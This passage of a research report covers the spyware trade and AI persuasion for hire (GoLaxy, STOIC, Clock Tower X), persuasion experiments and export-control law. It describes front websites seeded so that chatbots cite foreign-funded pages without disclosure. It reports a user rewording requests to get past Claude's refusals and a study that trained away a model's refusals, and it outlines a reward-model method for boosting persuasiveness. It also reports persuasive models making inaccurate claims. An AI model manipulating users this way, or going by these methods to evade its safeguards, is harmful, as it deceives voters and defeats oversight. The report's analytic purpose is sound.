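The comparison between Paragon and NSO suggests that the controls favoured spyware firms with American owners and better lists of customers. A buyer who wanted an Israeli phone-hacking tool could still get one from such a firm. Smalley (2026), in *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year*, reports that Paragon and REDLattice together took in $267 million in the year to June 2026, up 29 per cent. NSO took in $243 million in 2020. The combined figure includes REDLattice's other defence work, so the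 spyware share is smaller, but the growth is clear.

This is a real change, and arguably what the Biden administration wanted, since its order never ruled out commercial spyware altogether. A market led by firms that fear losing American contracts is probably safer for a Mexican or Saudi journalist than the market was in 2020. The change did not protect the Italians whom Paragon's customers targeted. Maria Villegas Bravo, an attorney at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told NPR (2026) that by paying for Graphite, the United States was supporting the market that other governments exploit.

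Nobody has measured whether fewer people had their phones hacked after the controls were imposed. Victims usually learn of an attack only if a company like Apple or WhatsApp warns them or a laboratory examines their phone. Both happen more often than they did in 2019, so known cases could rise even if actual cases fell. The evidence does indicate that the controls hurt the companies they named, especially those that needed American money, and that buyers and engineers found other firms.

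Paragon's next step may make the trade easier to watch. REDLattice plans to list on the Nasdaq around the end of 2026 by merging with a company already traded there. It would then have to publish accounts and disclose its main business risks. Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Smalley that the listing would make the company easier to hold to account but "isn't a good sign" for officials trying to limit the spread of hacking tools.

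## AI persuasion systems for sale

AI persuasion systems use language models to write or target persuasive messages, or to hold persuasive conversations. Firms sell these systems or use them for clients. Among these firms, only GoLaxy, which grew out of a Chinese state laboratory, clearly came from a state body. STOIC was an Israeli political marketing firm, and Clock Tower X belongs to an American campaign strategist. BlackCore used a language model to find Facebook groups for its personas. When a state is involved with the other firms, it is usually the customer.

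### GoLaxy's origins and customers

The Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, and one of the institute's deputy directors has chaired the company, according to an essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025). The German Marshall Fund found a version of GoLaxy's website from 2009, a year before the company's founding, that offered a "Public Opinion Monitoring System" to government and corporate clients, with the 2008 poisoned milk scandal as an example of a crisis the system could help them manage.

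Much of China's online influence industry developed to manage opinion at home. In 2016 a central directive made every level of government responsible for responding quickly when public anger built up online. Universities, courts, hospitals and tax bureaus began buying software to watch for it, and many vendors appeared. Some of their customers, including small cities with little international exposure, now also want to monitor Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts on them.

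Two Vanderbilt University researchers found 399 pages of GoLaxy's internal files and described them in August 2025. Axios could not verify the files, which were not yet public (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). Goldstein and Benson have since put them online in *The GoLaxy Documents*. GoLaxy publicly presents itself as a firm that gathers data and analyses sentiment, but according to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it claims in the files that it can reshape opinion for the Chinese government.

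### How GoLaxy's system works

The product is called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, analysed the files, and The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises the group's account of the four stages.

In the first stage, the software collects posts and news from many platforms, tracks which stories are gaining attention, and estimates the political stance of media outlets and prominent accounts. One weekly report on Taiwan covered 634,448 items. It was dated 25 November to 1 December 2023, six weeks before the presidential election there.

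In the second stage, the system profiles people and picks targets. GoLaxy claimed to have filtered 180,000 Twitter users in Hong Kong down to about 3,000 key actors and just over 100 opinion leaders. Its database on Taiwan covers 170 politicians, nearly 24,000 civic associations and more than 13,000 religious organisations, and includes a field for each political party's "attitude toward China". It also has about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for each resident. These came from closed databases, which suggests a leak or a government source.

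Users can query the Taiwan data to find out, for example, which politicians lead anti-China campaigns in a particular area. A related project aimed to sort people named in the news into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals, with at least 1,000 key people in each group.

In the third stage, writing, AI tools draft a message, rewrite it in several styles and produce longer pieces for a chosen audience. Another project planned at least 100 virtual personas that could converse in Mandarin, English and Hoklo, a language widely spoken in Taiwan, across ten scripted scenarios.

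Last, an operator uses a central dashboard to make hundreds of fake accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms post, comment and repost. GoLaxy's staff admitted that building convincing accounts in large numbers was still a bottleneck. Their solution, which was slow, was to give each worker one device, one cluster of accounts with foreign phone numbers and internet addresses, and a written procedure to follow for each type of account.

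A language model can write a thousand comments in a minute, but it does not make the accounts that post them look trustworthy. It clearly helps with foreign languages, since the German Marshall Fund notes that Chinese firms lack skilled staff who speak them.

### What the GoLaxy files do not prove

Some of the material appears to be a pitch to senior leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so it is better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted them to believe than of what the system could do.

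A project overview lists customers that include the national internet regulator, the Taiwan Affairs Office and a military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan, but the list does not show what each customer bought. The military unit could have paid for monitoring and never used a fake persona. Procurement records are unlikely to show what it bought, because Chinese military units rarely publish the details of their purchases.

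There is little evidence of live operations. Doublethink Lab attributed only four social media accounts to GoLaxy with confidence, partly because engineers named in the files had followed or befriended two of them. The German Marshall Fund concludes that the known accounts were at an early stage, that people were running them, and that the fully autonomous systems were mostly still in testing.

Axios reports an allegation that GoLaxy used AI personas before Taiwan's January 2024 election and to defend the 2020 national security law in Hong Kong. It also names DeepSeek's reasoning model as one of the firm's tools, but DeepSeek did not release that model until January 2025, so any earlier campaigns must have used other software, perhaps much simpler.

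Accounts of GoLaxy's American files conflict. The Vanderbilt researchers counted profiles of at least 117 members of Congress, and The Record reports that they were Republicans. Doublethink Lab describes a dashboard template covering every member of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023. The number 117 appears in both accounts, which suggests that someone may have misread the files. GoLaxy said it had not collected data targeting American officials, and its known deployments seem to have been only in Asia.

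None of the published material shows that the system changed anyone's opinion. GoLaxy's state origin is well documented, but nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control (Defense One, 2025). The company meets the first two parts of the migration test, but its known clients for influence work are Chinese state bodies. Two of its partners, subsidiaries or affiliates of Meiya Pico and iFlytek, have been on the US Entity List since 2019 over abuses in Xinjiang.

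### STOIC

In June 2024 the New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had hired STOIC, a Tel Aviv political marketing firm, for about $2 million to influence American opinion on the war in Gaza. The ministry denied hiring the firm. STOIC used fake accounts posing as Americans, including Jewish students and African Americans, to comment under the posts of politicians and news outlets.

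STOIC used OpenAI's models to write and edit articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X, and to invent names and life stories for personas. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reports that OpenAI also found some activity aimed at elections in India. OpenAI closed the accounts in May 2024. Meta banned the firm and sent it a letter demanding that it stop.

Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 pages and one group. About 500 accounts had followed the pages, and about 2,000 had followed the Instagram accounts. If the whole $2 million had been spent on Facebook and Instagram, each follower would have cost about $800, but the money also paid for work on X and for websites. Real users often replied to the comments by calling them propaganda.

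Ben Nimmo, who investigated influence operations for OpenAI, told reporters that all the operations the company had caught mixed AI text with human writing. He thought AI helped with volume and translation but did not solve the main problem of getting the material to people in a credible way. GoLaxy's staff had the same trouble with their accounts.

If the New York Times identified the client correctly, the state paid STOIC. There is no public evidence that the state also gave the company military or intelligence methods.

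### Clock Tower X

Brad Parscale, who had dismissed Cambridge Analytica's personality profiles, was digital director of Trump's 2016 campaign and a manager of his 2020 campaign. In September 2025 his Ohio firm, Clock Tower X, registered as an agent of Israel under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The 1938 law lets people do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government, provided they register, file their contracts and label what they distribute. Because of these requirements, far more is known about Clock Tower X than about STOIC, though Israel reportedly paid for both.

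Havas Media Germany, part of a French advertising group, signed the contract with Parscale on Israel's behalf. The stated purpose was a national campaign against antisemitism. According to Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025), at least 80 per cent of the content had to suit Gen Z, people then in their early teens to late twenties, and paid advertising had to reach at least 50 million impressions (displays of an item on a screen) a month.

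The contract also measures the firm's effectiveness by "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war*. No results for this measure are publicly known.

Sludge (2026), a newsletter about money in politics, reports that the price rose from the original $6 million to $9 million in December 2025. The Intercept (2026) found in a later filing that the firm had received more than $15 million through Havas by May 2026. In June, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a new agreement for $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million in all. The attached order describes it only as "Digital Advertising". The widely quoted total of $46.5 million matches the sum of the $15 million and the $31.5 million, so it includes fees that Havas had agreed to pay but had not necessarily paid.

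According to The Intercept, Parscale passed some of the money to SparkFire, an AI chatbot company that ran a mass texting campaign, and to a firm run by the Republican strategist Mike Shields. More than $500,000 went toward advertisements with Salem Media, a conservative broadcaster where Parscale is an executive.

Much of the material has little to do with antisemitism. In February, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a page from the website Allyvia that argued for an American-owned nuclear facility in Israel. Sludge found material that presented the killing of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, as the inevitable end of a conflict that Iran had started in 1979.

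The firm has kept up its filings with the Department of Justice, which lists 38 submissions of published material between 29 May and 2 August 2026. The filings are public, but few of the young Americans who saw the advertisements are likely to have read them.

### Getting into a chatbot's answers

The contract's most unusual clause requires websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". When someone asks a chatbot about current events, it often searches the web, picks a few pages and summarises them. A firm can publish pages that answer likely questions in the hope that the chatbot will pick one. Chatbot developers also collect web pages to train their models, so the same pages could influence later models, though nobody has shown that Clock Tower X's material has done so. Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he used front websites to influence search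 engines.

In July 2026 the news site Drop Site News published a test of the method in which it asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered yes, with Allyvia as its top source. According to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026), the answer did not indicate that a foreign government had paid for the site.

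Allyvia carried the legally required label at the foot of the page. But the law requires the agent to label its own material, and this duty does not cover Perplexity's summary of it. A disclosure that works on a leaflet can therefore be lost when people read a chatbot's summary instead of the page.

The same article describes a think tank that published 124 reports in nine days. Piro Inc., a separate firm from Parscale's, ran the think tank with Israeli money. YAC News describes the reports as largely AI-written, which is plausible at that pace. YAC News is an activist outlet and discloses that it used Anthropic's model Claude to help research and draft the article, but the contracts it relies on are public.

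Domestic campaigners can use the same technique. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of fake local news sites in at least 14 American states, with names like "Wolverine State Report". The Israeli security firm VisionHeight found that the sites repeated sentences such as "Candidate X is the stronger choice" hundreds of times, changing the issue each time. The repetition would put off human readers, but it gives a search tool an exact answer to find. Many news sites block the programs that big AI companies use to collect web pages, but these sites' settings specifically allowed them. Perplexity cited one of the sites as its first source. VisionHeight does not know who is behind them.

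These tests show that a paid-for page can end up in a chatbot's answer. They do not show how often this happens to ordinary users, who may word their questions differently, or whether the answers changed anyone's mind. Obscure local races are probably the easiest target, because the chatbot may find few other pages about them.

### What AI companies see

AI companies get an unusual view of influence-for-hire because operators type their plans into the companies' models. In 2025 Anthropic described an operator who used its model Claude to run over 100 fake personas on X and Facebook for several clients with unrelated causes. Claude wrote the comments and decided when each persona should comment, like or share. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

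OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) later linked this operation to an actor OpenAI had banned in 2024. The actor had apparently switched to a competitor because of the ban.

Both companies grade operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised. Category One is content that stays in one community on one platform, and Category Six is content that leads to a policy response or a call for violence. The scale measures how far material spreads, so an operation can score highly without persuading anyone, although news reports sometimes call the grades severity ratings.

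| Operation | Who ran it | Who paid or directed it | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | A lone marketer | Unknown | 1 |
| About 70 fake news sites | LKM Company, France | Unknown | 2 |
| Malaysian voter targeting | BBS Bilisim, Istanbul | Unknown | 2 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | A single operator | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | 3 |
| Invented journalists on the Iran war | An Iranian group, possibly for hire | Unknown | 4 |
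| Sham Latin American think tank | A Russian group | Unknown | 5 |

The first four cases are in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers accounts the company banned between December 2025 and August 2026. LKM is a digital advertising agency whose software used Claude to rewrite real news stories with a political slant, sometimes in opposite directions for different audiences. The software published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under invented bylines, and more than 250 fake accounts on X promoted them. The sites supported whichever side seemed to suit the customer. Many articles backed the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo in its conflict with Rwanda, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government was directing the work. Few real people responded to the articles.

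BBS Bilisim's product was closer to GoLaxy's. The Turkish technology firm combined census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 Malaysian constituencies on race, religion and royalty. About 1,000 fake accounts were warmed up before use, and users could set how many artificial views a politician should receive. One request was for a million views for the sitting prime minister. BBS Bilisim advertised the system as "military-grade", but there is no evidence of a military origin. The firm also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

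The Kenyan marketer used simpler methods, having Claude turn talking points into batches of 50 posts that looked like spontaneous public opinion. The marketer used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops.

Surveillance vendors are also moving into this market. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account it linked to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence firm. The user was building a system to sort people in Iran and the Gulf by location, social group and politics, and to write briefings in formal Arabic with suggested counter-messages. The user had also prepared more than 255 fake accounts. The work was still a pilot, so it shows what S2T may have planned to sell.

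OpenAI published its highest ratings so far in October 2026. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western*, reports that the Russian group ran a "Social Research Center" whose Latin American employees wrote most of its material, apparently without knowing who employed them. The group also made a fake recording of a Bolivian water company employee warning that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government's denial helps to explain the rating of 5, though officials also deny rumours that few people believe.

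The Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The articles often drew few comments. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a commercial firm but did not name one.

Most operations still score 1 or 2. OpenAI found no meaningful breakout in the China-linked campaigns it exposed in June 2026. The operations with higher scores had real people or institutions to spread their material, such as unwitting employees, editors or, in one Russian case that Anthropic rated 4, a radio station in the Central African Republic. AI made the content easier to produce, but the operators still needed someone with an audience to spread it.

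The ratings may also underestimate some operations because Anthropic often catches a campaign before it launches and cannot follow the material after it leaves Claude. Its safeguards also have gaps. Claude refused some of BBS Bilisim's requests, including help with a document it identified as political defamation, but the user reworded them in milder terms and continued.

Neither company can see what customers do with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Several Chinese vendors, including GoLaxy, have built DeepSeek's models into their products. No AI company can cut off a customer's access to a model that runs on the customer's own computers by closing an account.

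## How well AI persuades and what it takes to build

A chatbot that argues with someone for a few minutes can move their political opinions by several points on a 100-point scale. Researchers have shown this repeatedly since 2025, mostly with paid participants. Real campaigns have to find their own audience, and no known study has measured whether a commercial AI persuasion system changed how anyone voted.

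### The largest experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments run in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, chatted with one of 19 language models and then rated the statement again. The researchers told the model which way to push the participant's opinion. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total and covered 707 issues.

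Participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. Across everything the team tested, the average effect was a 9.4-point shift on a scale of agreement, which does not mean that 9 per cent of people changed sides.

GPT-4o shifted people's views 41 per cent more in conversation than with a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

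The experiments also compared ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Comparison | Extra movement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Trend for each tenfold increase in training computing | 1.6 |
| General post-training by the developer | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Post-training to persuade | Open-weight models with and without it | 2.3 |
| Prompting | An instruction to supply facts and evidence against a plain instruction to be persuasive | 2.3 |
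| Personalisation | Models with and without data about the participant | 0.4 |

The small gain from personalisation weakens the case for the kind of targeting Cambridge Analytica advertised. But the experiment measured only what a file of personal details added, since even a model without one could adapt to a person's replies.

OpenAI has not explained what it changed between the two versions of GPT-4o. The 3.5-point gain is larger than the study's trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power, so a developer could make a model much more persuasive through a routine update.

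The models seem to persuade by making many checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change, and methods that added claims generally also added errors. The team's fact-checking software, which agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, it rated 62 per cent of claims as accurate when the model was instructed to use facts and 78 per cent otherwise. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of the claims inaccurate.

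When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims, but an operator who doesn't care about accuracy has no reason to remove them.

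### Training a model to persuade

The training method that worked has four steps:

1. Collect conversations in which people rate an issue before and after. The team used 56,283.
2. Score each conversation by how far the person's opinion moved.
3. Train a second model, called a reward model, to read a conversation up to any point and predict that movement.
4. In each new conversation, have the chatbot write 12 or 20 possible replies at every turn, and send the one with the highest predicted score.

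The team trained only the model that picks the replies and left the chatbot itself unchanged. They also tried a simpler method, training chatbots directly on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This made the chatbots more accurate but no more persuasive.

A well-funded firm could afford the data. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations take about 8,400 hours of people's time. At an assumed £10 an hour, that time would cost roughly £85,000, before platform fees and the time spent on survey questions. A lone marketer would struggle to pay this, but it is small compared with Clock Tower X's fees.

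The method also saves training computing. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, took about a fiftieth of the training computing estimated for GPT-4o. With a reward model picking its replies, its effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 GPT-4o. Based on the study's trend line, training a model with fifty times the computing would produce a similar gain.

Kobi Hackenburg concluded in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that very small, widely available models can be as persuasive as "massive, proprietary AI systems". In a later experiment, however, the March 2025 GPT-4o reached 11.8 points. The small model also depended on a large one, because the reward model that picked its replies was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained through OpenAI's service. Anyone who wanted to run the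 whole system privately would need an open-weight model to pick the replies, and the experiments did not test that.

For the leading commercial models, reward models added only about 0.6 points on average. The team suggests that these models' candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference.

Developers may not need most of the human conversations. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter open-weight model on 1,800 generated examples, with a larger model playing the listener. This costs far less, but persuading a simulated listener is poor evidence that the model could persuade a person. A model's refusals aren't much of an obstacle either. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), researchers overrode a model's remaining refusals by training it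 on conspiracy material before teaching it anything about persuasion.

### Voters, experts and actions

In December 2025 *Nature* published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues. Its four experiments covered the 2024 US presidential race, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants had three to five exchanges with a chatbot that argued for one side.

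*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment on the American presidential election with more than 2,000 participants. About six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. The campaign advertisements that Coppock's team tested in 2016 moved opinion by just over 1 point when converted to the same scale. This comparison somewhat overstates the chatbot's advantage, because Coppock's figure averages all viewers, while the 3.9 points covers only Harris's opponents, who have more room to move. About a third of the chatbots' effect remained more than a month later.

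Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so its effect in a real election is unclear (Nature Asia, 2025). Warning people could weaken the effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried over three rounds to correct people's mistaken beliefs about economics, and it was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. This gives sponsors with an obvious interest a reason to hide their involvement.

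*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against the most persuasive crowd workers from a four-round knockout tournament held over three weeks. These workers had time to prepare and were offered a bonus of £15 per conversation if they matched the AI. The AI still moved opinion further on British policy questions. The contest was in text, where a model can produce facts faster than anyone can type, so the result is weaker evidence about doorstep canvassing.

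People don't always act on the opinions they give in a survey. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour too, including whether people donated a bonus payment or worked at a clicking task to raise money. These were small acts within a study, and very different from turning out to vote.

The prompting results may not hold for every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared how persuasive leading models were on the US minimum wage and on college tuition for undocumented students. Telling the models to use facts changed some models' persuasiveness much more than others'.

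### What happens outside the laboratory

Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long, demanding political argument with a chatbot. If a campaign contacts 100,000 people, 1 per cent of them finish a conversation, and their opinions move by 10 points, the average movement across everyone contacted is 0.1 points, and perhaps 0.04 after a month. Based on the GPT-4o comparison, a written message would need only about 1.4 times as many attentive readers to have the same effect. That may be why the influence operations that AI companies have caught mostly produced posts and articles rather than conversations.

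AI does help operators produce more content. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (*Generative propaganda*, 2025) studied DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia, before and after its operators adopted AI tools. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, they examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that output had doubled while the articles stayed as persuasive as before. This finding does not show how many people read the articles.

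The best measurement of a live campaign covers Storm-1516, a Russian operation that invents stories and pays social media influencers to spread them. In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) followed 11 false stories from July 2023 to December 2024 about luxuries that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, or his wife had supposedly bought. The stories used words such as "Bugatti" and "Cartier", which hardly anyone had connected with the couple before, so the researchers could measure the share of posts and Google searches about the couple that contained those words, from four weeks before each story to four weeks after.

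| Period | Posts on X about the couple that mention the story | Posts that accuse them of corruption | Google searches about the couple that mention the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before | Under 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Week of release | 7.6% | 17% | 5.4% |
| Following week | 1% | 10% | 2.6% |

By the third week, all three shares were statistically indistinguishable from their starting levels. Because the operation kept releasing stories, it raised the share of posts accusing the couple of corruption by about a tenth over the full 18 months, or roughly one extra post in every hundred. Fact-checkers answered nearly every story, often quickly, but posts debunking the corruption claims made up less than 0.4 per cent of the discussion.

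The study has no control group, so other news in the same week could have affected the figures, though this is unlikely for a word like "Bugatti". Bots could also have inflated the number of posts, but the result held when the researchers removed accounts with few followers. The searches are harder to interpret because someone who searches for "Zelensky Bugatti" may believe the story, doubt it or just be curious.

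Earlier studies of the Internet Research Agency found no change in attitudes or votes. Warren and colleagues reply that those studies compared people who had seen the agency's posts with people who had not, and so missed anyone who heard the same claims second-hand. They also argue that an operation can succeed without changing beliefs if politicians mistake the amount of discussion about a topic for their supporters' opinion. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill said "any marketing company would be proud of" the stories' share of the conversation.

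The link to policy is still conjecture. The researchers' best example is Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of Congress, who shared a story about yachts while arguing against aid to Ukraine, but she already opposed that aid.

The study also did not separate AI's contribution from the influencers'. In 2026 the operation produced stories at twice the previous year's rate, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). Ukrainian intelligence says that a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, paid for the operation's servers and AI tools. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so its claim needs independent confirmation.

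### What is scarce

The hardest thing for an AI persuasion business to get is an audience.

Capable models are easy to obtain, since even a small open-weight one performed respectably in the experiments. The method is also public, because Hackenburg's team put its code and replication materials online. Several members of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so state researchers studying the dangers of AI persuasion helped publish a method that any vendor can use.

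Training data are harder to get, mainly because they are expensive. Participants in the published experiments were English-speaking adults in Britain, so a vendor working in Hausa or Tagalog would probably have to collect its own conversations or rely on simulated ones. A private collection of scored conversations is the only technical input its owner could still withhold from a competitor or foreign client.

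Verifying a fake account costs cents, and Jackson and Hendrix mention that X took down a network of 200,000 accounts. Accounts that people trust are much scarcer. BlackCore's fake websites attracted little attention in France despite their fake followers, while Storm-1516 paid influencers who already had large followings.

Operators no longer need to be able to write a good argument. Simply telling an AI model to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 for the best prompt. Operators still have to invent a story that people will repeat, and know which influencers will take the money and which editors won't check the story.

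Companies that run popular chatbots are an exception, because people already come to them with questions. Bailey and Torres note that people increasingly use language models in place of search engines. A firm that gets its pages into a chatbot's answers, as Clock Tower X's contract requires, can reach those people without persuading anyone to start a conversation.

Export controls on models would therefore restrict something vendors can already download. Rules for paid influencers, account sellers and chatbot companies would affect the part of the business that is still hard to build.

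## Could export controls cover AI persuasion?

Export law covers little AI persuasion today. It controls weapons, listed dual-use products, spyware and some kinds of help to foreign armies, and a persuasion firm can usually arrange its work to avoid supplying any of these. The firm can give a client a program, run the campaign itself or teach the client's staff to run it, so a rule against one of these may still allow the others.

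A licensing rule can apply to a product, the buyer's purpose, a named company or the person who does the work. Governments have tried all four on spyware. These controls hurt the firms they named, but customers and engineers found other firms. Persuasion is harder to control than spyware because the products look like ordinary marketing tools and much of the work needs no product.

### Model weights

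A language model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the first American export control on weights, in a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. For most destinations, developers would have needed a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion).

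The rule would have done little to limit AI persuasion. It exempted open-weight models, and outside estimates put even GPT-4o below the threshold. Customers could also use a stronger closed model through the developer's website, as STOIC did with OpenAI's, without holding the weights.

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of the rule, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation".

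According to Shibolet's *Q1 2026 International Trade Regulation Update* (2026), the US House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would let the Commerce Department restrict remote access to sensitive technology. The bill is mainly about Chinese and Russian customers who rent advanced chips through the cloud, and it still needed the Senate's approval. A similar power over hosted persuasion tools would cover more vendors than a control on model weights, but not those that run a downloaded model on their own computers.

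### Persuasion software

European law comes closest to covering persuasion software in its rules on surveillance. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) defines a cyber-surveillance item as a dual-use product "specially designed" to watch people covertly by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. The EU can require export licences for unlisted surveillance tools on human rights grounds, but only if they fit this definition.

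If a European firm built a system like GoLaxy's, the part that collects posts and profiles politicians might meet the definition, since it analyses data about named people without telling them. The part that writes messages and posts them through fake accounts would not, because it does not watch anyone. The firm could sell the two parts separately and need a licence for the profiling part at most.

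Even the profiling part might escape export controls. In October 2024, the European Commission released guidelines to help exporters decide when to alert the authorities, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict. Mondaq's *EU's New Export Due Diligence Guidelines* explains that an item counts as "specially designed" if covert surveillance was the main purpose of its development, even if it has other uses. A vendor could argue that it developed the profiling mainly to serve the messaging.

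Vendors could also cite the regulation's preamble, which treats items used for purely commercial purposes, including marketing, as generally free of the risks that justify control. Officials could answer that a tool for attacking a government's opponents is not purely commercial. But the same software may do both jobs, like the Kenyan marketer's template, which produced political posts and advertised shops.

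Globes' *Defense Ministry sets sights on ADINT companies* reports that Israel's Defense Export Control Agency has extended its restrictions to advertising intelligence, covert systems that identify people from the online advertisements they have seen. Firms in that business had previously worked without supervision. The agency could therefore control a persuasion product even if it came from the marketing industry. But advertising intelligence helps security organisations spy on people, which is close to what the agency already controlled. No known decision extends the restrictions to fake personas or persuasion software.

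If Israel's export controls covered AI persuasion, the declaration it requires from foreign buyers would rule out much of the trade. Kogosowski (2021) reported in *Israel tightens cyber export supervision, ahead of US Summit for Democracy* that the requirement covers intelligence systems as well as cyber ones. Israel Hayom's *Israel seeks to further tighten guidelines on cyber tech exports* (2021) adds that the declaration forbids targeting people for their political affiliation. A government that bought personas to use against the opposition would breach the declaration as soon as it used them. Israel could then revoke the licence, and the system could be shut down.

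### Training data and know-how

A vendor's private collection of scored conversations may be the most valuable thing it could export. European export controls cover technology as well as software, and even describing technology over the telephone can count as an export. But the technology must relate to a controlled item, and no control list includes persuasion data. Information in the public domain is generally exempt, which would include the code that Hackenburg's team published.

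American law restricts some of the personal data that a vendor might use for targeting. Since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has limited bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data, such as health records and precise locations, to China, Russia and four other countries. The rule's categories do not include political opinions expressed in a chat. A vendor could also avoid handling real people's conversations by training its model on simulated ones.

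### Services and training for foreign clients

European Union export controls barely cover a firm that runs a campaign for a foreign client, because the firm is exporting labour. The rules do cover "technical assistance", which includes training, consulting and passing on working skills. But the provider needs a licence only when the help relates to listed items and may serve one of a few military purposes, such as weapons of mass destruction or military use in a country under an arms embargo. A French consultant could therefore teach a foreign ministry to run fake personas without a licence, unless sanctions applied to the client.

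American arms rules require a licence for military training of foreign units, which they class as a "defense service", so an American who taught persuasion to a foreign army's psychological operations unit would probably need one. The same person could generally teach the same course to a communications ministry without a licence.

A July 2024 proposal in the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) would go further by requiring a licence for paid help that "creates, supports, or improves intelligence activities" of a foreign government, unit or force, or of its proxy or agent. The help could be training, consulting or analysis, with no weapon or other defence article involved. Payment would include gifts, lodging and political favours. The proposal had not become law when the Biden administration left office in January 2025.

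The proposed text does not mention propaganda or persuasion, so whether it applied would depend largely on the client. If a foreign intelligence service paid an American firm to study which villagers might turn against an insurgent group, the firm would be "providing analysis for" an intelligence activity. Officials would struggle to call it intelligence if a tourism ministry paid the same firm for 100 fake personas to praise the country's president. A seller could try to put a ministry or an advertising agency between itself and the intelligence service, although the words "proxy or agent" are meant to cover such arrangements.

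Some of the exceptions would also help influence firms. The proposal exempts translation, which is one of the main things foreign propagandists use language models for. It exempts ordinary business computing services, and training limited to general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities. A course on the psychology of persuasion might qualify for the training exemption, but supervised practice in running fake accounts would not.

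The State Department expected few licence applications because firms usually provide such help along with weapons or other articles that already need approval. It does not seem to have had marketing firms in mind. The Commerce Department's companion proposal, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (Federal Register, 2024), would restrict American support for foreign military and intelligence users. Neither proposal would bind an Israeli working in Israel.

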